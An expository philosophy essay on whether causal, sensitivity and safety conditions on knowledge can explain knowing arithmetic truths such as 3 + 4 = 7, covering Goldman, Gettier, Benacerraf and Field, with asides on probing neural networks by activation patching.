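# Causal theories of knowledge and correct answers to mathematical questions

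## Knowledge, luck and the causal condition

According to the causal theory of knowledge, a person knows a fact only if the fact is suitably causally connected to the person's belief in it. For example, someone who looks out of the window knows that it is raining because the rain caused that belief, through light, eyes and nerves. Alvin Goldman (1967) set out the theory in *A Causal Theory of Knowing* to repair an older definition of knowledge, under which beliefs that were true by luck could count as knowledge.

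The causal theory has trouble with arithmetic. Unlike rain, the number 7, if it exists, presumably causes nothing, yet most people know that 3 + 4 = 7 at least as securely as they know what the weather is doing. Artificial neural networks also often return correct answers to sums, and an experimenter can alter the inside of a network during a calculation to see what its answers depend on. This provides causal evidence about how the network reaches an answer, but not about the fact that makes the answer correct. It raises the question of whether reaching an answer in the right way could make up for the missing connection with that fact.

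### Justified true belief and Gettier's cases

A belief has to be true to be knowledge, but truth is not enough. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge*, William flips a coin and feels sure, for no reason at all, that it will land tails. It does land tails. William believed something true and didn't know it. What he lacked, it seems, was a good reason, and so the traditional analysis adds one: a person S knows a proposition p just in case p is true, S believes it, and S has justification for believing it. (A proposition is whatever a statement claims to be so. "Traditional" is a little generous, since the first philosophers to spell the analysis out were, according to the same entry, its twentieth-century critics.)

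Edmund Gettier (1963), in *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?*, showed that justification, truth and belief are not sufficient for knowledge. He relied on the premises that people can be justified in believing something false, and that if they are justified in believing one thing and correctly deduce another from it, they are justified in believing the second.

Goldman retells Gettier's second case in a trimmed form. Smith has strong evidence that Jones owns a Ford: Jones owned one for years and has just offered Smith a ride in one. Smith has no idea where another friend, Brown, is. He picks a town at random and forms the proposition that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona. An "either-or" proposition is true if one of its halves is, so Smith sees that this one follows from Jones's owning a Ford, and he believes it. But Jones doesn't own a Ford, because the car was a rental,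 and Brown, by coincidence, is in Barcelona. Smith's belief is therefore true, and he has reasoned impeccably from good evidence, but he plainly doesn't know that the proposition is true.

Philosophers now call any justified true belief a "Gettier case" if it is not knowledge because it is true by luck. Such cases are much older than the name. Around 770 the Indian philosopher Dharmottara described a traveller who mistakes a mirage for water, walks to the spot and happens to find water there under a rock. Unlike William with his coin, the traveller had a reason for his belief, but that reason had nothing to do with the water under the rock.

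One fairly natural repair is to forbid reasoning from falsehoods. Michael Clark proposed that all of a believer's grounds must be true, which deals with Smith's case, since his belief rests on the false claim about the Ford. Goldman thought this condition was too strong, and used an example from Keith Lehrer. Suppose Smith believes that someone in his office owns a Ford because he thinks two colleagues do, and he is right about only one of them. One of his grounds is false, but he still knows that someone in the office owns a Ford. The condition is also too weak. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia, a man in a park sees a perfect robot dog in a field that also contains a real dog he can't see. His belief that there is a dog in the field is true, and arguably he formed it just by looking, without inferring it from anything.

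### Goldman's causal condition

Goldman diagnosed Smith's case differently. Smith's proposition is true because Brown is in Barcelona, but Brown's being there played no part in causing Smith to believe it. If Smith had read a letter from Brown with a Barcelona postmark, we might well say that he knew. Goldman therefore proposed that S has knowledge of p exactly when "the fact p is causally connected in an 'appropriate' way with S's believing p". The part of this proposal that matters most for arithmetic is the causal condition, that a belief is knowledge only if it is causally connected with the fact that makes it true.

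The word "appropriate" is needed to rule out some causal connections, as a case in Berker's seminar handout *An Application in Epistemology* (2021) shows. A man falls downstairs and hits his head. The blow disrupts his brain and gives him wild beliefs, one of which happens to be that he has just hit his head. The fact caused the belief, but nobody would call the belief knowledge. Instead of defining "appropriate", Goldman listed the processes he had in mind: perception, memory, causal chains that the believer correctly reconstructs by warranted inference, and combinations of these. He deliberately left the list open, and was prepared to add extrasensory perception if conclusive evidence for it turned up.

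His lava example shows how the third item works. A mountain erupts and leaves lava around the countryside. Centuries later S finds the solidified lava and, knowing something about how lava forms, concludes that the mountain erupted. S knows that it did. In a second version, a man removes all the lava after the eruption. A century later another man, who knows nothing of the eruption, puts lava in the appropriate places to make it look as if there had been a volcano. S finds this lava and draws the same conclusion. The conclusion is still true, and S's evidence and reasoning may be just as good, but S doesn't know that the mountain erupted, because the eruption is not among the causes of S's belief.

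An unbroken causal chain from fact to belief is not sufficient for knowledge either. Goldman imagines a reporter who sees something happen and writes it up accurately. A misprint inserts a "not" into the story, but a reader overlooks the "not" and believes what the reporter originally wrote. The fact did cause the belief, but the reader thinks that the newspaper printed the truth, so he is wrong about an important link in the chain, and Goldman concludes that he lacks knowledge. Goldman requires believers to reconstruct only the important links correctly, though he admits that it is hard to say in general which those are.

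In the cases so far, the fact came before the belief and helped to cause it. Goldman calls this Pattern 1. If it were the only pattern allowed, nobody could know anything about the future unless causes could run backwards in time. Goldman therefore adds Pattern 2, in which the fact and the belief have a common cause. For example, T tells S on Sunday that he intends to go downtown on Monday. S believes him and infers that he will go, and on Monday he does. T's intention caused both the trip and S's belief that he would go, and this connection is enough for knowledge. If either link were missing, S would not know. If T changed his mind but kidnappers forced him downtown at gunpoint on Monday anyway, S's belief would be true only by luck, because T's intention would not have caused the trip.

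One objection is that common causes are too easy to find, since the Big Bang is presumably a cause of almost every fact and almost every belief. Berker points out that the reconstruction requirement blocks this objection, because hardly anyone has reconstructed the important links from the Big Bang to their own beliefs.

General facts raise a harder problem. The fact that someone in the office owns a Ford doesn't seem to cause anything beyond what Jones and his car cause. Goldman therefore allowed logical connections into the causal chain, so that if x is logically related to y, and y causes z, then x causes z. Berker's counterexample shows that this is too loose. Let x be the fact that I dropped the chalk and there are infinitely many primes. This fact entails that I dropped the chalk, and dropping the chalk caused it to break. By Goldman's principle, a fact partly about prime numbers therefore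 helped to break the chalk. A connection between arithmetic and our beliefs should be harder to establish than this.

According to Berker, Goldman disowned the causal theory of knowledge in 1976, and it now has virtually no defenders among epistemologists, though arguments in the philosophy of mathematics still rely on it, directly or indirectly. In an example Goldman published that same year, Henry drives through a county full of barn façades and happens to look at the one real barn. The barn causes his belief that there is a barn there, through ordinary eyesight, yet he seems merely lucky. The example counts against the claim that a causal connection is sufficient for knowledge, but not against the claim that one is necessary, which is the source of the trouble over arithmetic.

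### Truth-makers, necessary truths and abstract objects

A proposition's truth-maker is the fact in virtue of which it is true. Trogdon, in *Truthmaking*, gives the example that the fact that a ball is burgundy makes it true that the ball is red. This kind of making is not causal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Truthmakers* (2013) contrasts it with the way a potter makes a pot. The potter does something to clay, whereas the ball's being burgundy doesn't do anything to the proposition that it is red. The causal theory therefore involves two relations that are easy to confuse. The truth-maker makes the proposition true, and the causal condition requires that it also be causally connected with somebody's belief in the proposition. In Smith's case, Brown's being in Barcelona makes the proposition true but isn't causally connected with Smith's belief in it.

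The truth-maker of 3 + 4 = 7 is much less clear. One definition counts anything as a truth-maker if its existence entails the truth in question. But in classical logic, anything entails a proposition that could not have been false, so on this definition the leftovers in a refrigerator make it true that 3 + 4 = 7. A few philosophers accept that result. More often, philosophers respond that a truth-maker has to be relevant to what the proposition is about, which makes some fact about the numbers themselves the obvious candidate.

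A necessary truth is a proposition that could not have been false. Philosophers often explain this using possible worlds, which are complete ways things could have been. A necessary truth is true in all of them, while a contingent one is true in some and false in others. Brown could have stayed at home, so his being in Barcelona is contingent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Varieties of Modality* (2012), philosophers commonly hold that all mathematical truths are necessary. That a truth is necessary does not by itself mean that anyone can work it out just by thinking. On Saul Kripke's influential but contested view, gold could not have had an atomic number other than 79, yet chemists had to discover that by experiment.

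Numbers are also the standard example of abstract objects, as opposed to concrete ones such as rocks, trees and people. Philosophers have no agreed definition of abstract objects, but many define them negatively, as objects that are not located in space or time, or that neither cause anything nor undergo any effect. Platonists think that abstract objects exist and nominalists deny it, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abstract Objects* (2001) says only that numbers are abstract "if they exist". Either way, philosophers generally suppose that abstract objects are causally inert. Goldman avoided such cases by restricting his theory to empirical propositions, the ones we learn from experience.

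### Looking inside a network

A neural network is a large mathematical function arranged in layers. Its input, such as a sum, is encoded as a list of numbers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by stored values called weights, combines the results, applies another simple rule and passes the new numbers on. The last layer's numbers determine the output. Training adjusts the weights slightly over many examples until the outputs are close to the desired ones. Nobody specifies the steps the trained network uses to do its task, so people have to run experiments to find out what they are. After training, the weights stay the same from one question to the next, while the numbers the layers compute, called activations, vary.

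Activations are numbers in a computer's memory, so an experimenter can overwrite some of them during a run and let the rest of the calculation continue, which is called an intervention. *PatchLens* (2026) gives a simple example with a language model, a network that continues text. The model continues "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" in one run and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome" in another. In a third run, the experimenter enters the Colosseum text again but replaces the activation at one layer and one position in the text with the corresponding activation from the Eiffel Tower run. If the output shifts towards "Paris", that activation carried information that distinguishes the two cases. If nothing changes, the information was somewhere else. Researchers call this activation patching, and they can do it to a single unit or a whole layer (*Addressing divergent representations from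 causal interventions on neural networks*, 2025).

Patching shows what an answer depends on inside the network, so patching one activation gives evidence about only the last stretch of any causal chain from the Eiffel Tower to the answer. Such a chain plausibly exists, running through people who saw the tower and wrote about it in text used to train the model. This at least resembles Goldman's account of testimony, in which a fact causes a witness's belief, the belief causes an assertion, and the assertion causes a hearer to believe. Whether a language model correctly reconstructs the important links is a separate question.

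Knowledge presupposes belief, and it is controversial whether a network believes anything. The following discussion assumes, for the sake of argument, that a model's stable answer to a question can be treated as a belief. A common defence of this assumption draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that a system has a belief to the extent that we can predict its behaviour by treating it as an agent with that belief. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) adopts this view, but warns that the beliefs of language models are far less stable than those of people or animals, and that a change of context easily alters them. The assumption is therefore limited to stable answers, since an answer that changes when someone rephrases the question is a poor candidate for a belief. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) reports that attributing beliefs to models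 can be a useful way of describing them, but allows that a sceptic could accept all its results and still deny that the models believe anything.

Suppose a network reliably answers "7" when given "3 + 4". It might return 7 for every sum, have stored this one sum from its training data, or rely on a mix of rough rules that happen to give 7 here. Or it might carry out a procedure that gives the right result for any two numbers in some range, which is roughly what the algorithm condition, a proposed substitute for the causal condition, would require. The output is the same in each case. We could trace the luck in Smith's case to the fact itself, since Brown might easily have been in some other town, but we can't explain any luck in the network's answer that way because 3 + 4 could not have been anything except 7. What would have to be true of the network's workings for its answer to be more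 than luck?

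## Why facts about numbers cannot meet the causal condition

For a belief about the weather or about where Brown is, the causal condition gives a clear idea of what the belief needs beyond luck. If the same condition applies to arithmetic, it seems to rule out arithmetical knowledge altogether, for people as much as for networks:

1. A belief is knowledge only if it is causally connected with its truth-maker.
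2. The truth-maker of 3 + 4 = 7 is a fact about the numbers 3, 4 and 7.
3. Facts about numbers have no causal connections with anything.
4. So nobody knows that 3 + 4 = 7.

If facts about numbers have no causal connections, they fit neither of Goldman's patterns. Under Pattern 1, the fact that 3 + 4 = 7 would have to cause the belief. Under Pattern 2, something would have to cause both the belief and the fact, and presumably nothing caused 3 + 4 to be 7. Hardly anyone accepts the conclusion, so most philosophers treat the argument as a reason to give up one of the premises, though they disagree about which one.

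### Goldman's exemption

Goldman would not have applied the causal condition to facts about numbers. He restricted his theory to empirical propositions because he thought that the traditional analysis "is adequate for knowledge of nonempirical truths". On that analysis, someone who has a justified true belief that 3 + 4 = 7 knows it, and needs no causal connection with the numbers.

But a belief about arithmetic can be true by luck too. Suppose a pupil multiplies 17 by 24 on a calculator that has always worked until now. Its display has just jammed at 408, which happens to be the right answer. The pupil's belief is true and justified, but it doesn't seem to be knowledge. If we exempt arithmetic from the causal condition, we need another way to handle cases like this.

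David Lewis offered a better reason for the exemption, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Benacerraf Problem of Mathematical Truth and Knowledge*. He thought causal connections matter because they make our beliefs depend on the facts, so that if the facts had been different, our beliefs would have been too. Since 3 + 4 could not have been anything but 7, a causal connection would serve no purpose here. This explains why someone might drop the causal condition for necessary truths, but not what the pupil with the jammed calculator lacks.

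The exemption also needs a line between empirical and nonempirical knowledge, and some cases fall on both sides of it. Adam Morton, in *learning by doing*, a draft paper on mathematical knowledge, imagines a nineteenth-century physicist with abundant evidence that conserved quantities, such as energy, correspond to symmetries in the equations of physics. The physicist could have known this as a law of nature without any idea that it was also a mathematical theorem, which Emmy Noether proved in 1915. If there is one account of knowledge for physics and another for mathematics, it isn't obvious which applies to the physicist. Morton concludes that knowing something in mathematics can't be radically different from knowing anything else.

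### What logical connections let in

Goldman's theory contains a possible way round the argument, though he didn't design it for arithmetic. He holds that anything logically related to a cause also counts as a cause, a principle he meant to connect general facts with beliefs. For example, S sees George, John and Oscar die and infers that all men are mortal. Each man's mortality helps to cause S's belief, and the general fact that all men are mortal is logically related to each man's mortality, so the general fact also counts as a cause of the belief.

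Berker, in *An Application in Epistemology*, points out that Goldman needs "logically related" to cover entailment in both directions. "All men are mortal" entails "George is mortal". In the office example the entailment runs the other way, since the fact that Jones works there and owns a Ford entails that someone in the office owns a Ford. Berker has a counterexample for this direction too, involving a piece of chalk called Chalky and the set whose only member is Chalky. Someone dropped Chalky, which caused it to break. The fact that someone dropped Chalky also entails that the set exists. Goldman's principle therefore implies that the set's existence helped cause the chalk to break.

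The result is even worse for a necessary truth, because in classical logic every proposition entails it. Suppose a teacher tells S that 3 + 4 = 7, and S believes it. The fact that the teacher spoke caused the belief and entails that 3 + 4 = 7, so by Goldman's principle the fact that 3 + 4 = 7 also caused the belief. The same reasoning works if S got the belief from a jammed calculator or a blow to the head, since whatever caused the belief also entails that 3 + 4 = 7. It also makes the fact that 3 + 4 = 7 a cause of every belief that has a cause, including S's belief that it is raining. Neither Goldman nor Berker draws this conclusion, but it follows from the principle if we allow the direction of entailment that the office example needs. The causal condition would then not exclude any true belief about arithmetic, even one that is true by luck.

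Goldman could reply that S must also reconstruct the important links correctly. But the link between the teacher's remark and the sum is now an entailment that holds only because the sum is a necessary truth. S would already have to know that 3 + 4 = 7 to reconstruct it. The reply would therefore rule out lucky beliefs only by presupposing the knowledge the theory was supposed to explain.

Berker's own repair replaces entailment with grounding, the relation between a fact and whatever it holds in virtue of. Xanthippe is a widow because Socrates died, which is a case of grounding, and Socrates died because he drank the hemlock, which is a case of causation. In Berker's "becausal" theory, a chain between a fact and a belief can contain both kinds of link. This blocks the trivial result, because 3 + 4 = 7 doesn't hold in virtue of anything the teacher did.

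The repair removes the bad connection between the sum and the belief, but it doesn't obviously supply a good one. Berker drops the restriction to empirical knowledge and suggests two ways of knowing facts that have no natural grounds, mainly with facts about right and wrong in mind. A rationalist can say that we grasp some of them by intuition. An empiricist can say that we reason back to them from observable facts that hold partly because of them. In arithmetic, we might start from the fact that a bowl holds seven pieces of fruit, which is true partly because it holds three apples and four oranges and partly because 3 + 4 = 7. But that reasoning would need a background theory of how numbers apply to fruit, and Berker admits that causal and becausal theories both have trouble explaining how anyone gets their first background theories.

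### Benacerraf's dilemma

Paul Benacerraf (1973), in *Mathematical Truth*, argued that the problem comes from two reasonable requirements on any account of mathematical truth. Mathematical sentences should work the same way as similar sentences about other things, and the account should let us understand how people know mathematical truths.

Benacerraf compares "There are at least three large cities older than New York" with "There are at least three perfect numbers greater than 17". (A perfect number is the sum of the smaller numbers that divide it, as 28 = 1 + 2 + 4 + 7 + 14.) Both sentences seem to mean that at least three things of some kind stand in a certain relation to a named thing. The first is true because certain cities are older than New York. If the second works the same way, "17" is a name like "New York", and the sentence can't be true unless there are numbers such as 28. Similarly,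 "3 + 4 = 7" would be true because of a relation among three objects. This parallel is the main support for the premise that a fact about numbers makes "3 + 4 = 7" true.

Gottlob Frege and W. V. Quine had argued that numbers exist on similar grounds. Frege pointed out that we speak of "the number 1" as we speak of objects, and he took equations to be statements of identity between objects. Quine held that anyone who accepts that there is a prime number between 1000 and 1010 is committed to the existence of such a number, namely 1009.

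Benacerraf favoured a causal account of knowledge, on which a person knows that a sentence is true only if they stand in some causal relation to the things its names and other expressions refer to. This is stricter than Goldman's causal condition, which requires a causal connection with the fact but doesn't mention the objects involved in it. In Benacerraf's example, Hermione knows that she is holding a black truffle because she sees that she is, and in seeing this she presumably sees the truffle. If numbers are outside space, time and causation, nobody stands in any causal relation to 17.

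Benacerraf also relied on a causal theory of reference, in which a name reaches us through a chain of speakers back to whoever first named the object. If this holds for numerals, we can't even talk about 7 without some causal link to it. But the theory mostly explains how names pass from one speaker to another. John Burgess and Gideon Rosen point out that it leaves open whether the first speaker needed causal contact with the thing named.

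One way out is to deny that "17" names an object the way "New York" names a city. Benacerraf calls a view "combinatorial" if it explains mathematical truth by the form of sentences, typically by whether they follow from certain axioms, without mentioning objects. We can then know that 3 + 4 = 7 by writing out a derivation and checking it. But these views have trouble explaining why a sentence that follows from the axioms should be *true*. The simplest of them also conflict with the incompleteness theorems, which show that the usual axioms for arithmetic, if consistent, leave some sentences neither provable nor refutable. Incompleteness doesn't affect 3 + 4 = 7, which has a short proof, but the question of what connects proof with truth remains for it too.

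Benacerraf assumed that we have some mathematical knowledge, and he hoped that someone would find an account that met both requirements.

### Doubts about the causal requirement

Most critics of Benacerraf's argument have attacked its causal half. Justin Clarke-Doane (2016), in *What Is the Benacerraf Problem?*, writes that this version of the problem is no longer very persuasive, because the causal theory also has trouble explaining knowledge outside mathematics, such as knowledge of general truths and of events far away in space and time.

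Colin McGinn, in *Against Causal Epistemology*, thinks the causal theory fails for every kind of knowledge. He imagines a world in which God or Nature has arranged for people's beliefs to match the facts reliably, although the facts don't act on their minds. McGinn thinks these people would have knowledge. But if God arranged the match, God's decision is a common cause of the facts and the beliefs, as in Goldman's Pattern 2. The people lack a correct reconstruction of how the facts and their beliefs are connected, so the example counts more against the requirement to have one than against the causal condition itself.

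McGinn's point about introspection seems stronger. People know what they are thinking without a sense organ that carries signals from their thoughts. Some states, such as being in pain, are barely distinct from the belief about them. Goldman had tried to handle these by counting identity as a limiting case of causal connection, much as zero is a limiting case of a number. This saves the theory by stretching "causal" to cover a case in which nothing needs to cause anything else.

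The causal requirement still has defenders. Colin Cheyne (2001), in *Knowledge, cause, and abstract objects*, argues that only a connection between fact and belief can assure us that a belief is true, and that this connection must be causal. He has also suggested a narrower requirement that applies only to knowledge that something exists. Even this would threaten knowledge of arithmetic on Benacerraf's reading of "3 + 4 = 7", which makes the sentence true only if 7 exists.

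Lewis holds that mathematics refutes any causal account of knowledge offered as a general theory. He has the better argument about small sums, because we have much more reason to think that people know that 3 + 4 = 7 than to accept any general theory of knowledge. But rejecting the causal theory doesn't explain how people know it. W. D. Hart complained that "superficial worries" about causal theories distract from the real problem, which is how creatures in the natural world can know anything about abstract objects.

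### Steiner's weaker condition

Mark Steiner proposed a less demanding connection in 1973, the year of Benacerraf's paper. He agreed that people don't causally interact with numbers, but he thought that mathematical truths still belong in the causal explanation of mathematical beliefs. A full explanation of why S believes that 3 + 4 = 7 would use some scientific theory, perhaps about S's brain, and scientific theories presuppose mathematics. The fact that 3 + 4 = 7 could therefore help explain S's belief.

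Mathematics meets this condition too easily. A scientist would need the same arithmetic to explain why S believes that it is raining, why the pupil trusts the jammed calculator, or why somebody else believes that 3 + 4 = 8. If 3 + 4 = 7 appears in all of these explanations simply because science uses arithmetic, its presence in one of them can't distinguish knowledge from a lucky guess.

*Causal or Conditional or Explanatory-Relation Accounts*, an encyclopedia article on theories of knowledge, describes a similar requirement that if S knows that p, then the fact that p must help to explain S's belief. The article acknowledges that testing this idea requires a definition of explanation. For arithmetic, the definition would have to specify how the fact that 3 + 4 = 7 helps to explain S's belief in that sum without also helping to explain every other belief.

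### Field's challenge

Hartry Field states the problem without relying on any theory of knowledge. As Marco Panza explains in *On Benacerraf's Dilemma, Again* (2017), Field starts from the claim that, for most mathematical sentences, if mathematicians accept "p", then p. Platonists think that this pattern holds, and Field challenges them to explain it. If numbers have no relation to us that would explain why our beliefs about them tend to be right, the accuracy of those beliefs would be "a huge coincidence". Field thinks that this consequence would undermine our belief in a theory, whatever other reasons we had for accepting it.

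Mathematicians accept most theorems because someone has proved them from axioms, so the platonist mainly has to explain why mathematicians accept true axioms. Panza adds that the rules of deduction need explaining too, since they have to lead from mathematical facts only to further mathematical facts. He also thinks that the challenge makes sense only for beliefs that belong to accepted theories. Mathematicians have many conflicting hunches about unproved claims, and platonists don't need to claim that these are mostly right.

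Field thinks he can explain why the accepted axioms are *consistent*, meaning that they don't lead to a contradiction. When mathematicians discover a contradiction, they revise the axioms, and over time this weeds out the inconsistent ones. But a set of claims can be consistent and still be false.

The challenge differs from ordinary scepticism because, as Clarke-Doane stresses, Field grants for the sake of argument that our mathematical beliefs are true and that we have some justification for them. If we grant the same about perception, we can use evolution and the physiology of the senses to explain why our perceptual beliefs are reliable. The platonist doesn't have to explain the reliability of mathematical beliefs now, since people could reasonably trust their eyes long before anyone understood how eyes work. The challenge undermines those beliefs only if an explanation seems impossible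 in principle.

Whether it does may depend on what counts as an explanation. Ivan Kasa and Eileen Nutting argue that Field assumes the explanation must be causal, which brings back much of Benacerraf's requirement. Øystein Linnebo points out that some correlations have good non-causal explanations. He and Clarke-Doane have both asked what a satisfactory explanation would have to show. One possibility is that it would have to show that our beliefs could not easily have been false.

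Another objection, from Burgess and Rosen, is that the supposedly remarkable pattern comes down to just two facts: a certain vast hierarchy of sets exists, and people believe that it does. The platonist then seems to have less to explain, but even a single belief can be true by luck, as William's belief about his coin was.

### More numbers, or none

In *A Platonist Epistemology*, Mark Balaguer answers the challenge with what he calls full-blooded platonism, the view that every mathematical object that could exist does exist. If so, mathematicians don't need any contact with the objects. They only have to describe them consistently, because any consistent description will be true of some objects. Field agrees that this would make mathematical knowledge intelligible.

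Full-blooded platonism gives up the idea that at most one of two rival consistent theories is true. It treats theories that seem to disagree about the same thing, such as rival theories of sets, as true descriptions of different objects. Ordinary and modular addition offer a similar case. In ordinary addition, 3 + 4 = 7. In addition modulo 5, which keeps only the remainder after division by 5, 3 + 4 = 2. Everyone can accept both results because they concern different operations.

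This may explain why mathematicians don't end up with false axioms, but it doesn't explain why someone who has settled on ordinary addition gives 7 rather than 8 as the answer to a sum. The answer 8 is inconsistent with the usual axioms and definitions, and a person could still make that mistake however many other mathematical objects exist. Getting sums right depends on calculating correctly as well as on having true axioms.

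Field's own solution is nominalism, the view that there are no numbers. Taken as a claim about numbers, "3 + 4 = 7" is then false. Statements about all numbers are true, but only because there are no numbers to make them false. On this view, mathematicians' beliefs don't match any facts about numbers, so there is no coincidence to explain. But nobody can know something false, so Field agrees that nobody knows that 3 + 4 = 7, if that is a claim about numbers.

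We can say that there are exactly two apples without mentioning the number 2: there is an apple, another apple, and no more. In the same way, a nominalist can say that a bowl containing only three apples and four oranges contains seven pieces of fruit. The fruit can cause beliefs in the ordinary way, so the causal condition presents no special difficulty for knowledge about what is in this bowl, even if facts about numbers cannot meet it.

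The difficulty arises again with the general claim that three things of one kind and four of another always make seven things. Restated without numbers, this claim is a truth of logic, and logical truths don't seem to cause our beliefs any more than numbers do. According to Clarke-Doane, a problem like Field's arises for logic and morality too, even for people who don't think these subjects have special objects of their own. If he is right, restating mathematical claims without numbers doesn't solve the problem.

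### Causal accounts of mathematical belief

The remaining option is to argue that mathematical facts can affect our beliefs. Penelope Maddy has argued that people perceive some mathematical objects, namely sets of physical things. On her view, someone who opens a refrigerator and sees three eggs also sees a set of three eggs, in the same place as the eggs. The belief that this set has three members is then ordinary perceptual knowledge. This could account for some simple beliefs about small collections, but it is harder to see how it would cover numbers far larger than any collection we can take in at a glance, or the parts of set theory with no observable instances.

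Morton's account starts from the way we learn through touch, and doesn't depend on perceiving abstract objects. A person counting the coins in a pocket puts three fingers on three coins, feels around with the thumb for another and finds none. The person learns how many coins there are from which movements succeed and which fail. Morton thinks that in mathematics we similarly try out images, definitions and lines of argument, and the mathematical facts limit what we can do with them.

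Morton compares mathematical facts with laws of nature. Gravitation is causally relevant to a planet's orbit, but it is hard to make sense of supposing that there was no gravitation at all. We can more easily suppose that the planet had a different position or speed, and work out how its orbit would have differed. In his arithmetical example, a vet who sees only dogs and cats has five dogs and seven cats on the day's list, which makes twelve animals. If there had been fewer dogs and as many cats, the list would have been shorter. The fact that 5 + 7 = 12 isn't an event and doesn't cause the list to have twelve animals, but it is a background condition on how many animals there can be. Similarly, when a person adds by moving imaginary beads on an abacus, three beads and four beads can only make seven.

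Morton admits that none of this gives a direct causal connection between a mathematical fact and a belief. He still calls the connection causal because he uses "causal" for background conditions as well as causes. If we use the word only for causes, facts about numbers still fail the causal condition.

The wider meaning brings back the trouble with Steiner's proposal, because arithmetic is also a background condition for the working of a jammed calculator and of a brain that produces the answer 8. On Morton's more specific condition, the particular fact has to shape the particular thinking that leads to the belief, and it matters what else the person would have concluded by thinking in the same way. Someone who competently uses an imaginary abacus to add 3 and 4 would have got 9 for 5 + 4. The jammed calculator would have shown 408 for that sum too. We can describe this difference entirely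 in terms of how the person and the calculator arrive at their answers to various questions, without supposing that either has any causal contact with the number 7.

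## Conditions that exclude lucky belief in necessary truths

Most of the conditions philosophers have proposed in place of the causal condition are meant to distinguish cases like competent adding on an imaginary abacus from cases like reading a jammed calculator. These conditions concern how the believer arrived at the belief, or what the believer would have concluded in other circumstances, and they don't require the fact to cause anything.

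To compare these conditions, suppose Nora wonders whether 91 is prime, meaning that no whole number divides it except 1 and 91. She decides to believe that it is prime if a coin lands heads and that it isn't if the coin lands tails. The coin lands tails, so she believes that 91 isn't prime. Her belief is true, because 91 = 7 × 13, but she plainly doesn't know it.

The traditional analysis already excludes Nora, since she has no good reason for her belief. It has more trouble with someone who has a good reason. Roland and Cogburn (2011), in *Anti-Luck Epistemologies and Necessary Truths*, imagine that Sam's neighbour has damaged Sam's calculator without his knowledge, so that it labels every number prime. Sam enters 131,071 at random, and the calculator labels it prime, which it is. If we can be justified in trusting a calculator, Sam's belief is justified and true, but he was lucky to choose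 a prime. A condition against luck should exclude Sam as well as Nora.

### Sensitivity

A belief is sensitive if the believer would not have held it had it been false. Robert Nozick made sensitivity central to his account of knowledge in *Philosophical Explanations* (1981). The requirement works well for ordinary facts. Suppose someone glances at Big Ben at three o'clock and believes that it is three, but the clock stopped exactly twelve hours earlier. Had it been five to three, the clock would still have shown three and the person would still have believed it. The belief is insensitive, so it isn't knowledge. The test must hold the method fixed, which here is looking at that clock and trusting it.

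To apply the test to Nora, we ask what she would have believed if 91 had been prime. On David Lewis's standard account, "if A had been true, B would have been true" is true if B is true in the possible worlds most like ours in which A is true. There are no possible worlds in which 91 is prime, so any conditional that begins "if 91 had been prime" is vacuously true, meaning that no world makes it false. Nora's belief therefore counts as sensitive, and so does any belief in a necessary truth, however the believer came by it. According to Clarke-Doane, Lewis accepted that believing a necessary truth is "an infallible method of being right".

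Nozick knew about the difficulty and, according to Roland and Cogburn, who rely on Ernest Sosa's account of him, stopped applying the sensitivity condition to necessary truths. But his theory also required that if the proposition were true and the person formed a belief about *whether* it is true, she would believe it. Ball (2016), in *Knowledge, Safety, and Questions*, reads Nozick as using this idea of a belief about whether something is so to deal with necessary truths. This requirement excludes Nora, whose coin might just as well have landed heads and led her to believe that 91 is prime, but not Sam, whose calculator would have displayed "prime" for 131,071 every time he checked.

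Another option is to keep the sensitivity condition and revise the account of conditionals. Not all conditionals with impossible antecedents seem true. Roland and Cogburn's example is that if Hobbes had managed to square the circle, *Leviathan* would have been a more important book than the *Critique of Pure Reason*. That seems false, although nobody could have squared the circle. In *How Mathematics Can Make a Difference* (2017), Sam Baron, Mark Colyvan and David Ripley try to give such conditionals definite content. They use structural equations, which specify how each quantity in a model depends on others, to work out how physical facts would differ if we changed the mathematics in impossible ways.

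If we can make sense of 91 being prime, Nora fails the sensitivity test, because the coin would presumably have landed tails anyway. For someone who divides 91 by 7 on paper and gets 13, the result depends on whether we let the change in arithmetic affect what she writes. If we do, she would have found a remainder, and her belief is sensitive. If we don't, she would still have written 13, and her belief is no more sensitive than Nora's. As Roland and Cogburn point out, a defender of sensitivity needs an account of worlds where necessary falsehoods are true, and of which of them resemble ours while the believer's method stays the same.

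Clarke-Doane thinks a non-trivial version of the condition might also exclude too much. If atoms arranged like a car had failed to make up a car, we would still have believed that there were cars. If that kind of insensitivity undermined our beliefs about numbers, it would presumably also undermine our belief that we are sitting in a car.

### Safety

A belief is safe if the believer could not easily have held it falsely by the same method. In terms of possible worlds, the belief is true in nearly all nearby worlds where the person forms it in the same way. The leading defenders of the safety condition are Timothy Williamson, Duncan Pritchard and Sosa, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Safety Condition for Knowledge*. To test whether the belief about Big Ben is safe, we need only consider worlds in which the person walks past a few minutes earlier or later.

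Safety seems to avoid the trouble with impossible antecedents, since Nora could have believed that 91 is not prime. But this belief is true in every possible world, including the nearby ones in which she holds it. In this simple form, safety excludes neither Nora nor Sam.

Pritchard at first restricted his theory to contingent propositions. Hirvelä, in *Global Safety*, uses an example from John Greco to show that this restriction doesn't remove the problem. Fred is colour-blind and believes, correctly, that the frog in front of him is green. He could not easily have met a frog of another colour, because of how the local frogs evolved and because no others could easily have got there. Fred's belief is contingently true, yet it is safe for much the same reason as Nora's, since that particular belief is not false in any nearby world.

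Williamson and Pritchard both respond by considering what else the method could have led the person to believe. Williamson discusses a similar belief, also formed by tossing a coin, and says the method could just as easily have produced a false belief in a different proposition. Pritchard's later version of safety requires that in nearly all nearby worlds where the person forms a belief on the same basis, that belief is true, whatever it is about. Nora fails this test because the coin could easily have landed heads. Sam fails it too if he could easily have entered a different number. His calculator would have classified 131,073 as prime, although it is divisible by 3.

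This method-relative form of safety must limit which other beliefs count. Williamson counts only propositions "close" to the original one, but he doesn't explain closeness in a way that clearly covers arithmetic. If two propositions are close only when both could easily have been true, a necessary truth is never close to a necessary falsehood, so Nora's belief again counts as safe.

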